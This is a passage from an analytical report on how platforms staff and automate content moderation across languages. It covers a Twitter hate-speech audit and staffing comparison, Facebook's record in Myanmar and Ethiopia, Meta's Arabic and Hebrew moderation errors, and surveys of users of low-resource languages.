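The random samples for the eight languages contained 706 hateful tweets, and 20.4% of these had disappeared. Twitter had suspended the accounts behind 8.6%. The other 11.8% were individual deletions, which Twitter or the users might have made. Hateful tweets disappeared only 2.6 percentage points more often than other tweets, with a confidence interval from −0.4 to 5.6, so there may have been no difference.

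Tonneau and colleagues did not test whether removal rates follow moderator numbers. For a rough comparison, the table below includes staffing figures from X's first DSA report. The third column divides these by the number of tweets per day, excluding retweets, implied by the audit's figures.

| Language | Moderators, late 2023 | Moderators per million tweets a day | Hateful tweets in the sample | Share removed | 95% interval |
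|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 64 | 74 | 16% | 10–26% |
| English | 2,294 | 46 | 58 | 26% | 16–38% |
| French | 52 | 18 | 181 | 20% | 15–26% |
| Portuguese | 41 | 4 | 32 | 9% | 3–24% |
| Spanish | 20 | 2 | 97 | 18% | 11–26% |
| Arabic | 12 | 1 | 76 | 22% | 14–33% |
| Turkish | not listed | | 151 | 23% | 17–31% |
| Indonesian | not listed | | 37 | 24% | 13–40% |

Across the six languages with staffing figures, there is no visible relationship between moderators per tweet and removal rate. The rank correlation is −0.09, where 1 would mean the same order on both measures and 0 no relationship. German had the most moderators per tweet and the second-lowest removal rate, although platforms faced fines of up to €50 million under German law at the time for systematically failing to remove illegal content. Arabic had the fewest moderators per tweet and a higher removal rate than German,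 French or Spanish.

That is very weak evidence that staffing doesn't matter. All the intervals in the table overlap. Each language had so few hateful tweets that Tonneau and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about 18 to 26 percentage points, so they could have missed one language having twice the removal rate of another. Their main test found no significant difference between languages. A version using a third of the data and a test on account suspensions both found one, but neither could identify a particular language as the source. The staffing figures also come from a year after the tweets, when Twitter had changed owners and dismissed many of its staff.

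Arabic is also a special case because Twitter suspended 27% of the Arabic-language users in the sample who had not posted a hateful tweet, probably largely for spam, and only 12% of those who had. A high Arabic removal rate is therefore weak evidence of how Twitter polices hate speech. If we leave out Arabic and count only suspensions, the rank correlation with staffing rises to 0.8. Six languages are too few to settle the question, because a single language can change the result that much.

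The differences between kinds of content were much clearer. About 56% of scam tweets and 50% of tweets with adult content disappeared, against 20% of hateful ones. Twitter had the same staff for all three. Scams and pornography may be easier for software to detect, and Twitter may have given their removal higher priority.

### A simulation of more reviewers

Because the real data could not show what extra staff would achieve, Tonneau and colleagues simulated it. Software gives each tweet a score for how likely it is to be hateful, combines this with the attention the tweet has already received, and puts the highest-scoring tweets at the front of a queue. Moderators work through as much of the queue as they can:

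share reviewed = (moderators × tweets per hour × hours per day) ÷ (reviewers per tweet × tweets per day)

The researchers assumed that a moderator reviews 100 tweets an hour for eight hours and that three moderators check every tweet. They also assumed that 31% of X's moderators worked on hate speech, matching its share of manual decisions in 2024. On these assumptions, about 25 of the 81 German moderators work on hate speech and can review about 6,700 of 1.3 million tweets a day, or 0.5%. About six of the 20 Spanish moderators do so and can review about 1,700 of 12 million, or 0.014%. The German share is nearly forty times the Spanish one.

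Under these assumptions, X's reported staff would have prevented 24.5% of users' engagement with hate speech, averaged over the six languages. The reduction was meaningful in English, French and German but close to zero in Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. To prevent 80% of this engagement in all eight languages, X would have needed about 7,200 moderators with one reviewer per tweet, or three times as many with three reviewers per tweet.

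The simulation can't show that staffing predicts results, because that link is built into it. Reviewers make no mistakes, and every hateful tweet they review is removed immediately. The simulation is more useful for showing where extra moderators would help most. About 1,000 moderators would be enough for a large reduction in German, but Arabic would need at least ten times as many, partly because there are far more Arabic tweets and partly because the software ranks them less well. Equal numbers of moderators per post would therefore still leave Arabic users with weaker protection.

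### How well the ratios survive the objections

Automation does not necessarily replace human moderators, though companies can argue that it makes their number less important. Software made the vast majority of the 439 million decisions covered by *Trading nuance for scale*, and it is faster than people. AlgoSoc, the Dutch research programme that supported that study, reports that some manual decisions on French YouTube content took more than 100 days. But TikTok, which relies mainly on fully automated decisions according to *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), also has the most moderators per user in the Spanish comparison.

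Software also does much worse on hate speech than on spam. Tonneau and colleagues tested open-source classifiers, Google's Perspective API and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. None of the classifiers could find most of the hate speech in any language without also flagging many harmless tweets, and results were particularly poor for non-European languages. GPT-5.1 found much of the hate speech but raised many false alarms. The test may be somewhat unfair to GPT-5.1, because its instructions defined hate speech more broadly than the human annotators' instructions did, for example by including attacks based on age, disability and disease. Newer models may do better.

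The classifiers ranked tweets well, with about half of all hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of scores. But in Spanish, that top 3.2% would be about 390,000 tweets a day, and somebody has to decide which of them to remove. For languages with little training data, the software itself may work poorly. *Think Outside the Data*, based on interviews with 22 experts who work on Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua, attributes this partly to tech companies that don't share user data and invest little in less profitable markets. If those experts are right, the languages with few moderators will often have weak software too.

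How multilingual moderators are counted matters more for some platforms than for others, and on X it cannot explain the gap. According to Zhong's *Twitter only has about a dozen people moderating half of Europe*, fewer than 10% of the team in 2023 mainly spoke a language other than English. Removing all of them from the English count would raise Spanish from 7% of English's allocation to less than 8%. Counting secondary languages makes more difference. But even if the 15 primary and 41 secondary entries for Spanish in X's report for April to September 2024 were 56 different people, Spanish would reach only about 21% of English's allocation, compared with 5.5% for the 15 alone.

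YouTube's figures are much less stable. It listed 17,507 English-language moderators in the reports that the Center for Social Media, Tech and Democracy used, but only 4,187 about a year later. Its Spanish figure fell less, from 675 to 543. If the amount of content in each language had stayed the same, Spanish's allocation relative to English would have more than tripled, even though YouTube had fewer Spanish moderators. Part of the drop may be because YouTube began to publish a separate figure for "Agnostic" reviewers in between. The average of 55% therefore depends heavily on whom YouTube counted as an English moderator.

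Meta's count for Spanish rose from 147 to 3,110 over roughly the same period, most likely because Meta began to include its reviewers for Latin America. If a platform reports only its EU team, dividing that team by the worldwide volume of Spanish will make staffing look far worse than it is. This may affect the YouTube result but not the X result, because X's figures covered its worldwide team.

A language might also reasonably have fewer moderators if its users post less harmful content. The audit allows a rough check for hate speech, which made up 0.60% of tweets in French, 0.32% in Spanish, 0.25% in Arabic, 0.19% in English and 0.11% in Portuguese. Portuguese has 9% as many moderators as English on X per tweet, but about 16% as many per hateful tweet. Spanish falls from 7% to about 4% on the same measure, and Arabic to about 5%. The hate speech shares are based on a few dozen hateful tweets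 per language, and the pattern may differ for fraud or child abuse.

Finally, the tweets are from a single day in 2022, while the moderator counts are from 2023 and 2024. X changed greatly in between, and some groups of users may have left faster than others. But Spanish would match English only if its volume relative to English had fallen to about a fourteenth of what it was, which is hard to believe. German's lead over English is much smaller, and an ordinary shift in who uses X could have reversed it.

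## Investigations of Facebook's failures in Myanmar and Ethiopia

The EU figures are too limited to show whether a shortage of moderators leads to harm. The DSA does not cover the languages of Myanmar and Ethiopia, but journalists, activists, UN investigators and a former employee have revealed a good deal about how Facebook handled them. Their accounts give strong evidence of how little Facebook did and how many warnings it received, but much weaker evidence of how much of the violence would have happened without Facebook.

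### How many people reviewed Burmese posts

In 2012, only 1.1% of people in Myanmar used the internet. The government opened the phone market the next year, and the price of a SIM card fell from more than $200 to as little as $2. Phone companies then let customers use Facebook without paying for data. By 2015 Facebook had 7.3 million active users in the country, according to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018), and for many people it was the only site they used.

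Facebook was much slower to hire people who could read Burmese. Reuters took its earliest figures from messages Facebook employees sent to activists in a private chat group. The last staffing figure in the table comes from a Facebook manager, Warofka (2018), in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*. The user estimate beside it is from *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which Facebook commissioned from the consultancy BSR.

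| Date | Burmese-speaking reviewers | Active users in Myanmar | Users per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1 | not given | |
| Early 2015 | 2 | not given | |
| Later in 2015 | about 4 | 7.3 million | 1.8 million |
| June 2018 | about 60 | 18 million | 300,000 |
| November 2018 | 99 | about 20 million | 200,000 |

Before 2015, most reviewers of posts from Myanmar worked in English. A former reviewer in Manila told Reuters that when the team couldn't read a possible case of hate speech, they said so and left the problem to Facebook. Former reviewers also said they often had to judge 1,000 or more items a day. At that rate, four people could have handled about 4,000 items a day from more than seven million users.

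Accenture, the contractor that ran the operation, moved it to Kuala Lumpur by 2016 and gradually hired more Burmese speakers. Reuters gives no count for 2016 or 2017, so the team's size is unclear for the most important period. In August 2017, after militants from the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, attacked police posts, the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove about 700,000 Rohingya out of the country.

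The ratio of users to reviewers does not explain the failure by itself. In spring 2024, Meta had one Danish-speaking moderator for every 733,000 Facebook users in Denmark, according to the Danish study in the previous section. Myanmar had more than three times as many reviewers per user in late 2018. But Denmark had no recent history of ethnic massacres or organised campaigns against a stateless minority, so having few moderators carried far less risk there. Identifying dangerous gaps from staffing figures therefore requires considering what is happening in the country as well as how many people post.

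### Why reports and software failed

For several years, people in Myanmar could post in Burmese but had to report posts through an English-language system. Facebook introduced a Burmese reporting tool by the end of 2014, with help from local activists. In *Facebook and the Rohingya Crisis* (2022), a chronology of their dealings with the company, the activists call the tool "a road to nowhere" because Facebook did not have enough people to read the reports.

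The reporting rules caused other failures. In one case from the chat group, a user posted a photograph of an aid worker with a comment above it calling him a traitor to the nation. An activist reported the photograph, and Facebook replied that it did not break the rules. After six weeks of complaints, an employee explained that the activist had reported the photograph but not the comment.

UN investigators later had a similar experience when they reported a post that called a human rights defender a Muslim "national traitor", under which several people had called for his death. The Intercept's *Facebook Brushed Off the U.N. Five Separate Times Over Calls for Murder* (2018), citing the investigators' report, recounts that Facebook answered four times that the post did not break its rules. The investigators also messaged an official Facebook address and got no reply. Facebook removed the post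 several weeks later, after they went through a personal contact at the company, but they then found at least 16 copies.

Facebook also underestimated how long its reviews took. In June 2017 a manager told the activists that reviewers answered reports within six hours on average. The activists' own data later showed a median of nearly 48 hours, counting only the reports that Facebook reviewed.

In August 2018, Facebook acknowledged that people rarely reported harmful posts in Burmese. It blamed its reporting tools, problems displaying fonts and users' unfamiliarity with its rules, according to Global Voices.

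The font problem came from Zawgyi, the older way of encoding Burmese that most people in Myanmar used. Computers store text as numbers, and the international standard, Unicode, gives each character its own number. Zawgyi uses many of the same numbers for different characters or parts of characters. The same Burmese word is therefore stored as different numbers in the two encodings, and software built for one may read the other as nonsense. If Facebook searched posts using a list of slurs stored in Unicode, it would miss the same slurs typed in Zawgyi unless it first recognised and converted the text.

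Warofka writes that Zawgyi made automatic detection and reporting harder and limited support for Myanmar's other languages. But Zawgyi does not fully excuse Facebook, because the company's detection improved considerably before Burmese moved to Unicode, which happened only in 2019 according to Leung's *Digital Multilingualism and Platform Governance*. Facebook's own systems found 13% of the hate speech it acted on in Myanmar in the last quarter of 2017, 52% in the second quarter of 2018 and 63% in the third. The activists say that Facebook had no Burmese classifiers in mid-2017, after it had trouble using lists of slurs. Since detection improved this much with the same encoding, Facebook could probably have started earlier.

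Those percentages do not measure recall, because they leave out the hate speech that Facebook missed. In the third quarter of 2018, Facebook acted on about 64,000 items. Its systems found about 40,000 of them, and users reported most or all of the rest. In early August of that year, Reuters and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley had collected more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking Rohingya or other Muslims. The vast majority were still online, some after as long as six years. Facebook agreed that all the examples Reuters sent it broke its rules, and removed them.

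### The warnings

Activists began warning Facebook long before the army's campaign. Htaike Htaike Aung, who co-founded the Myanmar technology group MIDO, raised the problem with Facebook executives at conferences in November 2012 and October 2013. She and her colleagues followed up by email but got no answer. In November 2013 the filmmaker Aela Callan met Elliot Schrage, the company's head of communications and public policy. The contacts he gave her included a team then working mainly on bullying.

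In July 2014, two people died in riots in Mandalay after a false rumour of rape spread on Facebook and elsewhere. The government failed to reach the company at first and briefly blocked the site. Chris Tun, a consultant who then helped officials report posts to Facebook, told Reuters that they had to translate the posts into English because the company could not deal with Burmese.

Facebook received two further warnings at its headquarters in 2015. In March, the researcher Matt Schissler gave a talk there about anti-Muslim violence. The activists write that an employee asked him whether a genocide of the Rohingya was possible, and he said yes. In May, the entrepreneur David Madden told about a dozen employees that people were using the site to stir up hatred.

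Facebook responded to some of this by translating its rules, paying for campaigns on online behaviour and giving local groups a direct way to report emergencies. The activists' main complaint is that Facebook treated the problem as users behaving badly or reporting too little, when the activists had described organised groups with a political aim. The direct line also made unpaid volunteers responsible for finding the posts. They often reported in the evening, when the Facebook staff who managed the Myanmar market from Australia were asleep.

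On 9 September 2017, two weeks after the army's campaign began, one of the activists warned Facebook that messages spreading on Messenger could set off violence across the country. Mark Zuckerberg later told an interviewer that Facebook's systems had detected and stopped such messages. Six Myanmar organisations replied in an open letter that they were the "system" that had detected them, and Zuckerberg apologised.

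Most of this chronology comes from the people who gave the warnings, but Facebook has not disputed its main point. Facebook's policy director for the region told Reuters that the company had been "too slow to respond". For *The Social Atrocity* (2022), Amnesty International asked Meta what it had done after the Mandalay riots, but the company declined to discuss the years before 2017 because of ongoing lawsuits.

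### What the UN mission and BSR concluded

In 2018, a United Nations Human Rights Council fact-finding mission called for senior Myanmar officers to be investigated and prosecuted for genocide. It described Facebook as a useful instrument for people spreading hate, and said the company's response had been slow and ineffective, though it had improved in recent months. The mission regretted that Facebook could not provide data on hate speech in Myanmar, which it considered essential for judging that response.

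BSR worked on its assessment from May to September 2018. It consulted about 60 people from affected groups and other organisations, visited Myanmar twice and interviewed Facebook employees. Facebook paid for the work, but BSR kept editorial control. Local people told BSR that Facebook's rules were mostly adequate and that the problem was enforcement. They wanted reviewers who understood Myanmar's politics and conflicts as well as its main language, and BSR stressed the need to hire from different groups to avoid bias. A count of Burmese-speaking reviewers would not show whether they came from different groups.

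BSR concentrated on future risks and did not try to determine how fully or effectively Facebook carried out its policies, which limits what the assessment can prove. *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a commentary on the international law blog Opinio Juris, criticizes the assessment for avoiding the difficult questions that the UN mission had raised about social media and mass atrocities.

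Facebook acknowledged that before 2018 it had not done enough to stop people using the site to incite violence. It increased its Burmese-speaking reviewers to 99, began removing misinformation that could contribute to imminent violence, and stopped offering Zawgyi as an interface language to new users. In August 2018 it banned 20 people and organisations, including the army's commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing.

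### How much of the violence Facebook caused

Marzuki Darusman, chair of the UN mission on Myanmar, told the Human Rights Council in March 2018 that social media had played a "determining role" and had substantially added to the conflict, according to Time. The mission's report later that year was more cautious, calling the role of social media significant but saying that the extent to which Facebook posts had led to real-world violence and discrimination still needed an independent and thorough examination.

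There is good evidence that powerful people used Facebook to spread hatred. *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), by the UN-backed Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, analysed posts on 43 Facebook pages from July to December 2017 to establish the army's part in the hate campaign. Amnesty International quotes posts in which Min Aung Hlaing denied that the Rohingya existed as a people of Myanmar and praised the army's operations. Rohingya refugees told Amnesty that relations with their neighbours had become much worse since 2012, and one blamed religious leaders and the government for spreading hatred on Facebook.

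It is much harder to tell what would have happened without Facebook. The army had planned and carried out attacks on minorities for decades, and the state had excluded the Rohingya long before Facebook existed. After deadly riots in 2012, the International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, thought online rhetoric was unlikely to have been decisive because so few people were online. That argument was much weaker by 2017, when many more people were online, though soldiers acting on orders did not need Facebook to tell them whom to attack. In one Facebook group of Buddhist nationalists, interactions rose by 200% around the militants' attacks in August 2017. This shows that the group reacted to the violence, but not that its posts caused further violence.

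Facebook's defenders and critics also disagree about what it means to contribute to harm. The UN's principles on business and human rights distinguish between companies that cause harm, those that contribute to it and those that are only linked to it through their products. BSR put Facebook in the last group for hate speech, because users write the posts and Facebook forbids them. The Myanmar activists object that Facebook's algorithms recommended posts that provoked strong reactions, and that the company sold advertising to the army and to Ma Ba Tha, a Buddhist nationalist movement. If they are right, Facebook did more than fail to remove other people's posts, and having more Burmese moderators would have reduced the harm but not solved the problem.

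### Burmese moderation since then

Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) reports an outside test of Facebook's moderation. From August 2025 to July 2026, the group collected 232 public Facebook posts that it judged serious enough to restrict under international human rights law. More than half targeted the Rohingya. The researchers waited a month, reported the posts that were still up, and appealed when Facebook rejected a report.

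| Stage | Posts that disappeared | Posts still online |
|---|---|---|
| One month after collection | 132 | 100 (43%) |
| After reports | 3 | 97 (42%) |
| After appeals | 13 | 84 (36%) |

Facebook rejected 89 of the 100 reports and never answered eight. Most rejections came exactly 96 or 120 hours after the report, and most rejections of appeals came exactly 156 hours after the appeal. Human Rights Myanmar suggests that Facebook may close some cases automatically when a deadline passes, but it cannot rule out other explanations, such as batch processing.

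The 57% of posts that disappeared in the first month is hard to interpret because users may have deleted some of their own posts. The sample also does not represent all hate speech in Burmese. Human Rights Myanmar found posts through searches, recommendations and referrals, and it left out the most dangerous ones because it reported them immediately. The most worrying result is that a person in Myanmar who reported a post that had survived a month had about a 3% chance of getting it removed without an appeal.

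The test began after Meta had reduced automated enforcement worldwide. Meta's removals for hateful conduct fell from 12.2 million in the second half of 2024 to 2.5 million in the second half of 2025. Human Rights Myanmar cannot tell how much the reduction affected Burmese-language content, because Meta publishes only worldwide figures. BSR had recommended a separate enforcement report for Myanmar in 2018, and Warofka had agreed that more data on the country would be valuable.

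### Whether a DSA-style report would have revealed the problem in Myanmar

The DSA's form would have made the shortage of Burmese-speaking reviewers obvious. Facebook would have had to report one moderator in 2014 and about four in 2015, two years before the army's campaign. If it had no Burmese classifier, it would also have had no accuracy figures and few or no automated removals to report.

Facebook told activists in May 2014 that it had a single Burmese reviewer, and they could see that posts stayed up, but the public and most governments did not know the number. In August 2018, a Facebook official told Reuters that it was "impossible to know" exactly how many Burmese speakers the company had on the job, although it announced a figure of 60 that month. Publishing the number earlier might have helped, because Facebook seems to have responded more to public criticism than to private warnings.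 One person BSR interviewed said the company took real action only after the activists' open letter attracted attention.

The form would have missed much of the rest, including the English-language reporting tool and the 48-hour wait in Burmese. Facebook could have mentioned Zawgyi in the free-text field, but the form would not have required it. The figures also would not have shown that a report about a photograph did not cover the words above it. Activists found that problem by reporting posts and comparing the answers.

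### Missing classifiers in Ethiopia

War broke out in November 2020 between Ethiopia's federal government and the ruling party of the northern region of Tigray. Ethiopians speak more than 70 languages. The main ones include Amharic, a working language of the federal government; Oromo, which has the most native speakers; and Tigrinya, the main language of Tigray.

Much of what outsiders know about Facebook's work in Myanmar and Ethiopia comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, copied and gave to US authorities and journalists in 2021. In October of that year, Reuters reported that an employee's 2020 review of Facebook's safety systems had found "significant gaps" in countries at risk of violence, especially these two. Facebook had no classifier for hate speech in Amharic or Oromo. It also had none for misinformation in Burmese, two years after it had promised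 to do better in Myanmar.

CNN reported, based on the same documents, that Facebook had put Ethiopia in its highest priority group for countries at risk of conflict. In March 2021, an internal team warned that armed groups were using the site to incite violence against ethnic minorities and that the company's countermeasures were not enough. Haugen testified later that year that Facebook's safety systems supported only two of Ethiopia's six main languages.

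Untranslated rules were a problem in many countries. In 2019, Facebook had translated its community standards into only 41 of the 111 languages it officially supported. People who used the site in one of the other 70 could not read the rules in that language.

In response to the leaks, Facebook said that it now had software to detect hate speech in Amharic and Oromo, and had added staff who could review posts in Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya. It did not claim to have detection software for Tigrinya. In November 2021 it said that it had acted on more than 92,000 items of hate speech in Ethiopia between May and October, and that its systems had found about 98% of them before anyone reported them. As in Myanmar, that percentage leaves out all the hate speech the company missed. A very high percentage can even be a bad sign, because it can result from few people reporting posts or from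 reviewers rejecting most reports.

### Test adverts in Amharic

The campaign group Global Witness tested Facebook's claims in 2022. Working with the legal group Foxglove and an Ethiopian researcher, it took 12 examples of extreme hate speech in Amharic from Facebook, including calls to kill people or drive them out, and submitted them as adverts. Facebook approved all 12, and Global Witness withdrew them before anyone could see them. Meta replied that it should not have approved the adverts and that it had invested heavily in safety in Ethiopia. Global Witness then submitted two more, which Facebook also approved.

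Facebook checks adverts before they run, so they should be one of the easier places to stop a call for murder. But the test does not measure how well Facebook moderated Amharic in general, because Global Witness chose a small number of extreme examples and adverts go through a different review process from ordinary posts. Global Witness did not test Oromo or Tigrinya.

The group's other tests make it less clear that language was the cause. Facebook had approved all eight hateful adverts in a similar Burmese test in March 2022, which fits the idea that it protected some languages poorly. In July, however, it also approved hateful adverts for Kenya in English, after first rejecting some for their grammar and wording. Its checks on adverts may have been weak in every language. To separate the two explanations, Global Witness would have needed to submit the same messages in several languages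 to the same audience and compare approval rates.

### The case against Meta in Kenya

In December 2022, two Ethiopians and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation, sued Meta at the High Court in Nairobi. Moderators at a contractor there had reviewed Facebook posts from much of Africa, including Ethiopia. One of the Ethiopians, Abrham Meareg, is the son of a chemistry professor whom gunmen killed in November 2021. Facebook users had posted the professor's name and photograph with false accusations and threats. Abrham says that he reported the posts before the killing and that Facebook did not act in time. The other Ethiopian, Fisseha Tekle, is a human rights researcher who received threats on Facebook.

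The claimants want Meta to hire more moderators for African languages, stop its algorithms from promoting hateful posts and pay more than $1.5 billion into a fund for victims. Meta says it forbids incitement, employs people with local knowledge and keeps improving its detection in Ethiopia's most widely spoken languages. It also argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it is not based in Kenya. The High Court rejected that argument in April 2025 and allowed the case to proceed, but did not decide whether Meta was responsible for any of the harm.

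A trial could examine causation more precisely than the inquiries into Myanmar did, because the court could focus on specific posts without estimating Facebook's share of the blame for a war. It could ask when Meareg reported the posts, who at Meta or its contractor could read them, what they decided, and whether the killers had seen the posts. Meta holds many of the records needed to answer the first three questions. The last may be impossible to answer without evidence from the killers.

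A DSA-style report for 2020 would have shown that Facebook had no Amharic or Oromo classifiers. Outsiders could suspect this from the posts that stayed up, but they could not confirm it until Haugen leaked the documents. A report for 2021 would have been less useful, because by then Facebook had classifiers and reviewers to list. Meareg's complaints would have been included only in a total for the whole service.

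## Reviews, surveys and interviews on moderation errors in Arabic, Hebrew and other languages

In Myanmar and Ethiopia, Facebook mostly removed too little. Poor coverage of a language can also lead a platform to remove too much, and Meta made both mistakes in Arabic and Hebrew during the May 2021 fighting between Israel and Hamas. BSR, the consultancy that had assessed Facebook's role in Myanmar, later examined how this happened. Interviews with moderators and users in North Africa, East Africa, South Asia and the Andes suggest that some of the same weaknesses exist there too.

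### BSR's review of May 2021

In spring 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into a war between Israel and Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza. The fighting killed 254 Palestinians and 12 people in Israel, according to an account quoted in *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), a study of Arabic posts that Facebook censored. Civil society groups wrote to Meta, saying that it was restricting Palestinian speech and that antisemitism and incitement were spreading on its services. In September, the Oversight Board, a body Meta created to review its content decisions, recommended an independent examination of whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias.

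BSR did the work between September 2021 and April 2022, and Meta paid for it. BSR had access that outside researchers almost never get. It interviewed Meta's staff and affected people on all sides, analysed Meta's data on Arabic and Hebrew cases from Israel and Palestine, compared decisions made by software with those made by people, and reviewed individual removals and account restrictions.

BSR published no error rates. It judged Meta's data good enough to check what people said in interviews but not for formal disclosure. Nobody knew how much violating content users in Israel and Palestine had posted, because Meta measured this only for larger markets, such as all Arabic content.

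### Too much removal in Arabic, too little in Hebrew

BSR found both kinds of error in both languages, but in different proportions. Relative to the number of speakers, Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic content than Hebrew content. Its software had also flagged possible violations at a much higher rate in Arabic. In Hebrew, Meta had more often left violating posts up. This finding is less certain, because Meta had no measure of under-enforcement and BSR relied on internal documents and interviews.

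Much of the difference probably came from Meta's software. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so it could make automated mistakes on a large scale in Arabic, while hostile Hebrew posts were likely to stay up until somebody reported them. Meta had also lost Hebrew-speaking employees and contractors in the weeks before the fighting. On peak days cases rose to as much as ten times their usual number, and staff told BSR there were too few reviewers for either language.

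BSR thought Meta's Arabic classifier was probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for more common dialects. Meta may also have sent Palestinian posts to reviewers who spoke another dialect, in which case the classifier would have been trained on their mistakes. BSR presented these as likely causes of errors for Meta to investigate and did not measure their effect. Hebrew reviewers had an easier task because Hebrew is more standardised and most of its speakers live in Israel, so a fluent reviewer usually knows the context as well.

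A wrongful removal could do lasting damage. Meta gave users a "strike" for each violation, and strikes could make an account harder to find or push its posts down other people's feeds. If a user did not appeal a mistaken removal, the strike stayed in place.

Some of the errors had little to do with language skills. Meta bans praise of organisations on a list that draws on US terrorism designations, and at the time it made no exception for praising such a group's work as a government. Because Hamas governed Gaza, Palestinians were more likely than Israelis to break this rule when discussing local politics. Even a fluent reviewer who followed the rule would have removed more Palestinian posts. In another case, a worker at a contractor blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa after copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigade. This hid posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the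 holiest sites in Islam, from search results.

BSR found no sign that Meta had set out to harm either group, but concluded that its rules and systems had an unintentional bias against Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users. That conclusion concerns who suffered more from the errors. It does not establish that each decision in Arabic was less reliable, because the number of wrongful removals per user depends on two things:

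wrongful removals per user = removals per user × (1 − precision)

Suppose that Meta removed 1,000 posts per 100,000 Arabic speakers with 90% precision, and 200 posts per 100,000 Hebrew speakers with 80% precision. It would wrongly remove 100 posts per 100,000 Arabic speakers and 40 per 100,000 Hebrew speakers, even though a Hebrew removal would be twice as likely to be wrong. BSR acknowledged that it had no data on whether violations were more common in one language than in the other.

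A report like those the DSA requires would have exposed the missing Hebrew classifier, if the EU's form covered Hebrew. But it would not have exposed the loss of Hebrew-speaking staff in time, because platforms publish their figures for January to June at the end of August, three months after this war ended.

### What Meta promised and what it reported

BSR made 21 recommendations. Meta (2022) agreed to carry out ten and parts of four more, said it would study six, and rejected one. The table tracks the recommendations most relevant to language coverage.

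| BSR's recommendation | Meta's answer in 2022 | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Build a working Hebrew classifier | Already launched | Complete (2023) |
| Assess whether to build a classifier for Arabic dialects | Experiments under way | Complete (2023) |
| Work out what reserve staff Arabic and Hebrew need | Will do in part | Complete (2024) |
| Send Arabic posts to reviewers by dialect or region | Studying feasibility | Complete (2025) |
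| Check how accurately Meta enforces its rules on dangerous organisations in Arabic | Already doing so | No further updates (2023) |
| Track hate speech by the group it targets | Studying feasibility | Dropped (2025) |

Sending posts to reviewers who know the dialect took the longest. Meta (2023) reported that it had examined two years of data and concluded that routing posts by dialect would make its moderation of the most serious Arabic content more precise. The system was still in development when the next war in Gaza began in October 2023. Meta (2024) said that it had directed Arabic posts more appropriately during the war and had added moderation resources for Hebrew. The full system started in November 2024, three and a half years after the events that BSR reviewed.

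Meta (2025) counts 16 of the 21 recommendations as fully implemented. Meta says it was already doing four of these before the review. Its definition of "complete" also includes promises to carry out only part of a recommendation, as with reserve staff. For Arabic dialects, Meta decided to add software that recognises a post's dialect. This helps to find the right reviewer but does not by itself make a hostile speech classifier more accurate in Palestinian Arabic.

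None of the updates gives the number of Arabic or Hebrew reviewers, or an error rate before and after a change. Meta says it expects the dialect system to reduce errors. It presumably has some figures, since it used internal data to decide that the system was worth building, but outsiders cannot check whether errors have fallen. In 2024, the free speech organisation ARTICLE 19 argued in *Israel and Palestine* that Meta was still removing too much content about Palestine and that inflammatory speech in Hebrew was "running rampant".

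### A study of four languages

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a non-profit organisation in Washington, studied several companies over 18 months, though without the inside access BSR had to one company during a few weeks of crisis. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) compares the results for four languages, or groups of closely related dialects, that have little good text for training software: Maghrebi Arabic (the dialects of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia), Kiswahili, also called Swahili (spoken across East Africa), Tamil (mainly southern India and Sri Lanka) and Quechua (the Andes).

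CDT worked with a digital rights or internet research group in each region. These partners distributed an online survey to frequent social media users, who received $10 for taking part, and introduced the researchers to activists, moderators and content creators. The survey drew 562 responses, and 69 people, including moderators and company employees, gave interviews. CDT also held focus groups with 25 users in the Maghreb and round tables with 39 language technology experts.

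| Language | Survey answers | Interviews | Had content removed or restricted | Worried about hate speech | Worried about removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 147 | 17 | 58% | 82% | 78% |
| Quechua | 161 | 15 | 42% | 77% | 69% |
| Maghrebi Arabic | 111 | 14 | 41% | 77% | 62% |
| Kiswahili | 143 | 23 | 22% | 76% | 50% |

The Quechua numbers for survey answers and interviews are what remains of the totals after subtracting the other three languages.

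In every language, most respondents worried about hate speech, and about half or more worried about removals. Tamil speakers worried most about both. Bhatia and Elswah (2025), in *Moderating Tamil Content on Social Media*, describe users who see plenty of abuse in Tamil and believe that platforms unfairly target their own posts. Both complaints can be true because software that searches for certain words can remove a historian's post about the Tamil Tigers, the armed group that lost Sri Lanka's civil war, and miss an insult that isn't among those words. Several people told Bhatia and Elswah that platforms had removed old newspaper clippings about the group.

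The removal percentages measure how many respondents have ever had a post restricted. They are not error rates, because they include correct removals and rise with how much and how long people have posted. The respondents were not a random sample. People who hear about a survey from a digital rights group may be more political than other users, and more likely to have had trouble with a platform. Timing may also have mattered, since CDT surveyed the Maghreb in April and May 2024, during the war in Gaza, and surveyed Kiswahili speakers later that year. The gap between 58% for Tamil and 22% for Kiswahili is too large to be due to chance alone, but it may reflect who answered and when.

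The Quechua result is also hard to interpret. In the survey, 42% of respondents reported a removal or restriction, but that figure counts people regardless of the language they were writing in, and many Quechua speakers also post in Spanish. Several people told the researchers that platforms often left Quechua posts alone, so some of the removals were probably of Spanish posts.

Users also have little way of knowing why a platform acted. About two thirds of the Tamil speakers who had lost content thought the platform wanted to silence their opinion. A Moroccan Instagram user reported usually getting 20,000 views on stories but barely 1,000 on those that mentioned Palestine. That could be deliberate suppression, but BSR's review of 2021 found other possible reasons for such drops: earlier strikes, a temporary limit on all heavily reshared posts, and two Instagram faults that affected users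 worldwide.

### Moderators who do not know the dialect

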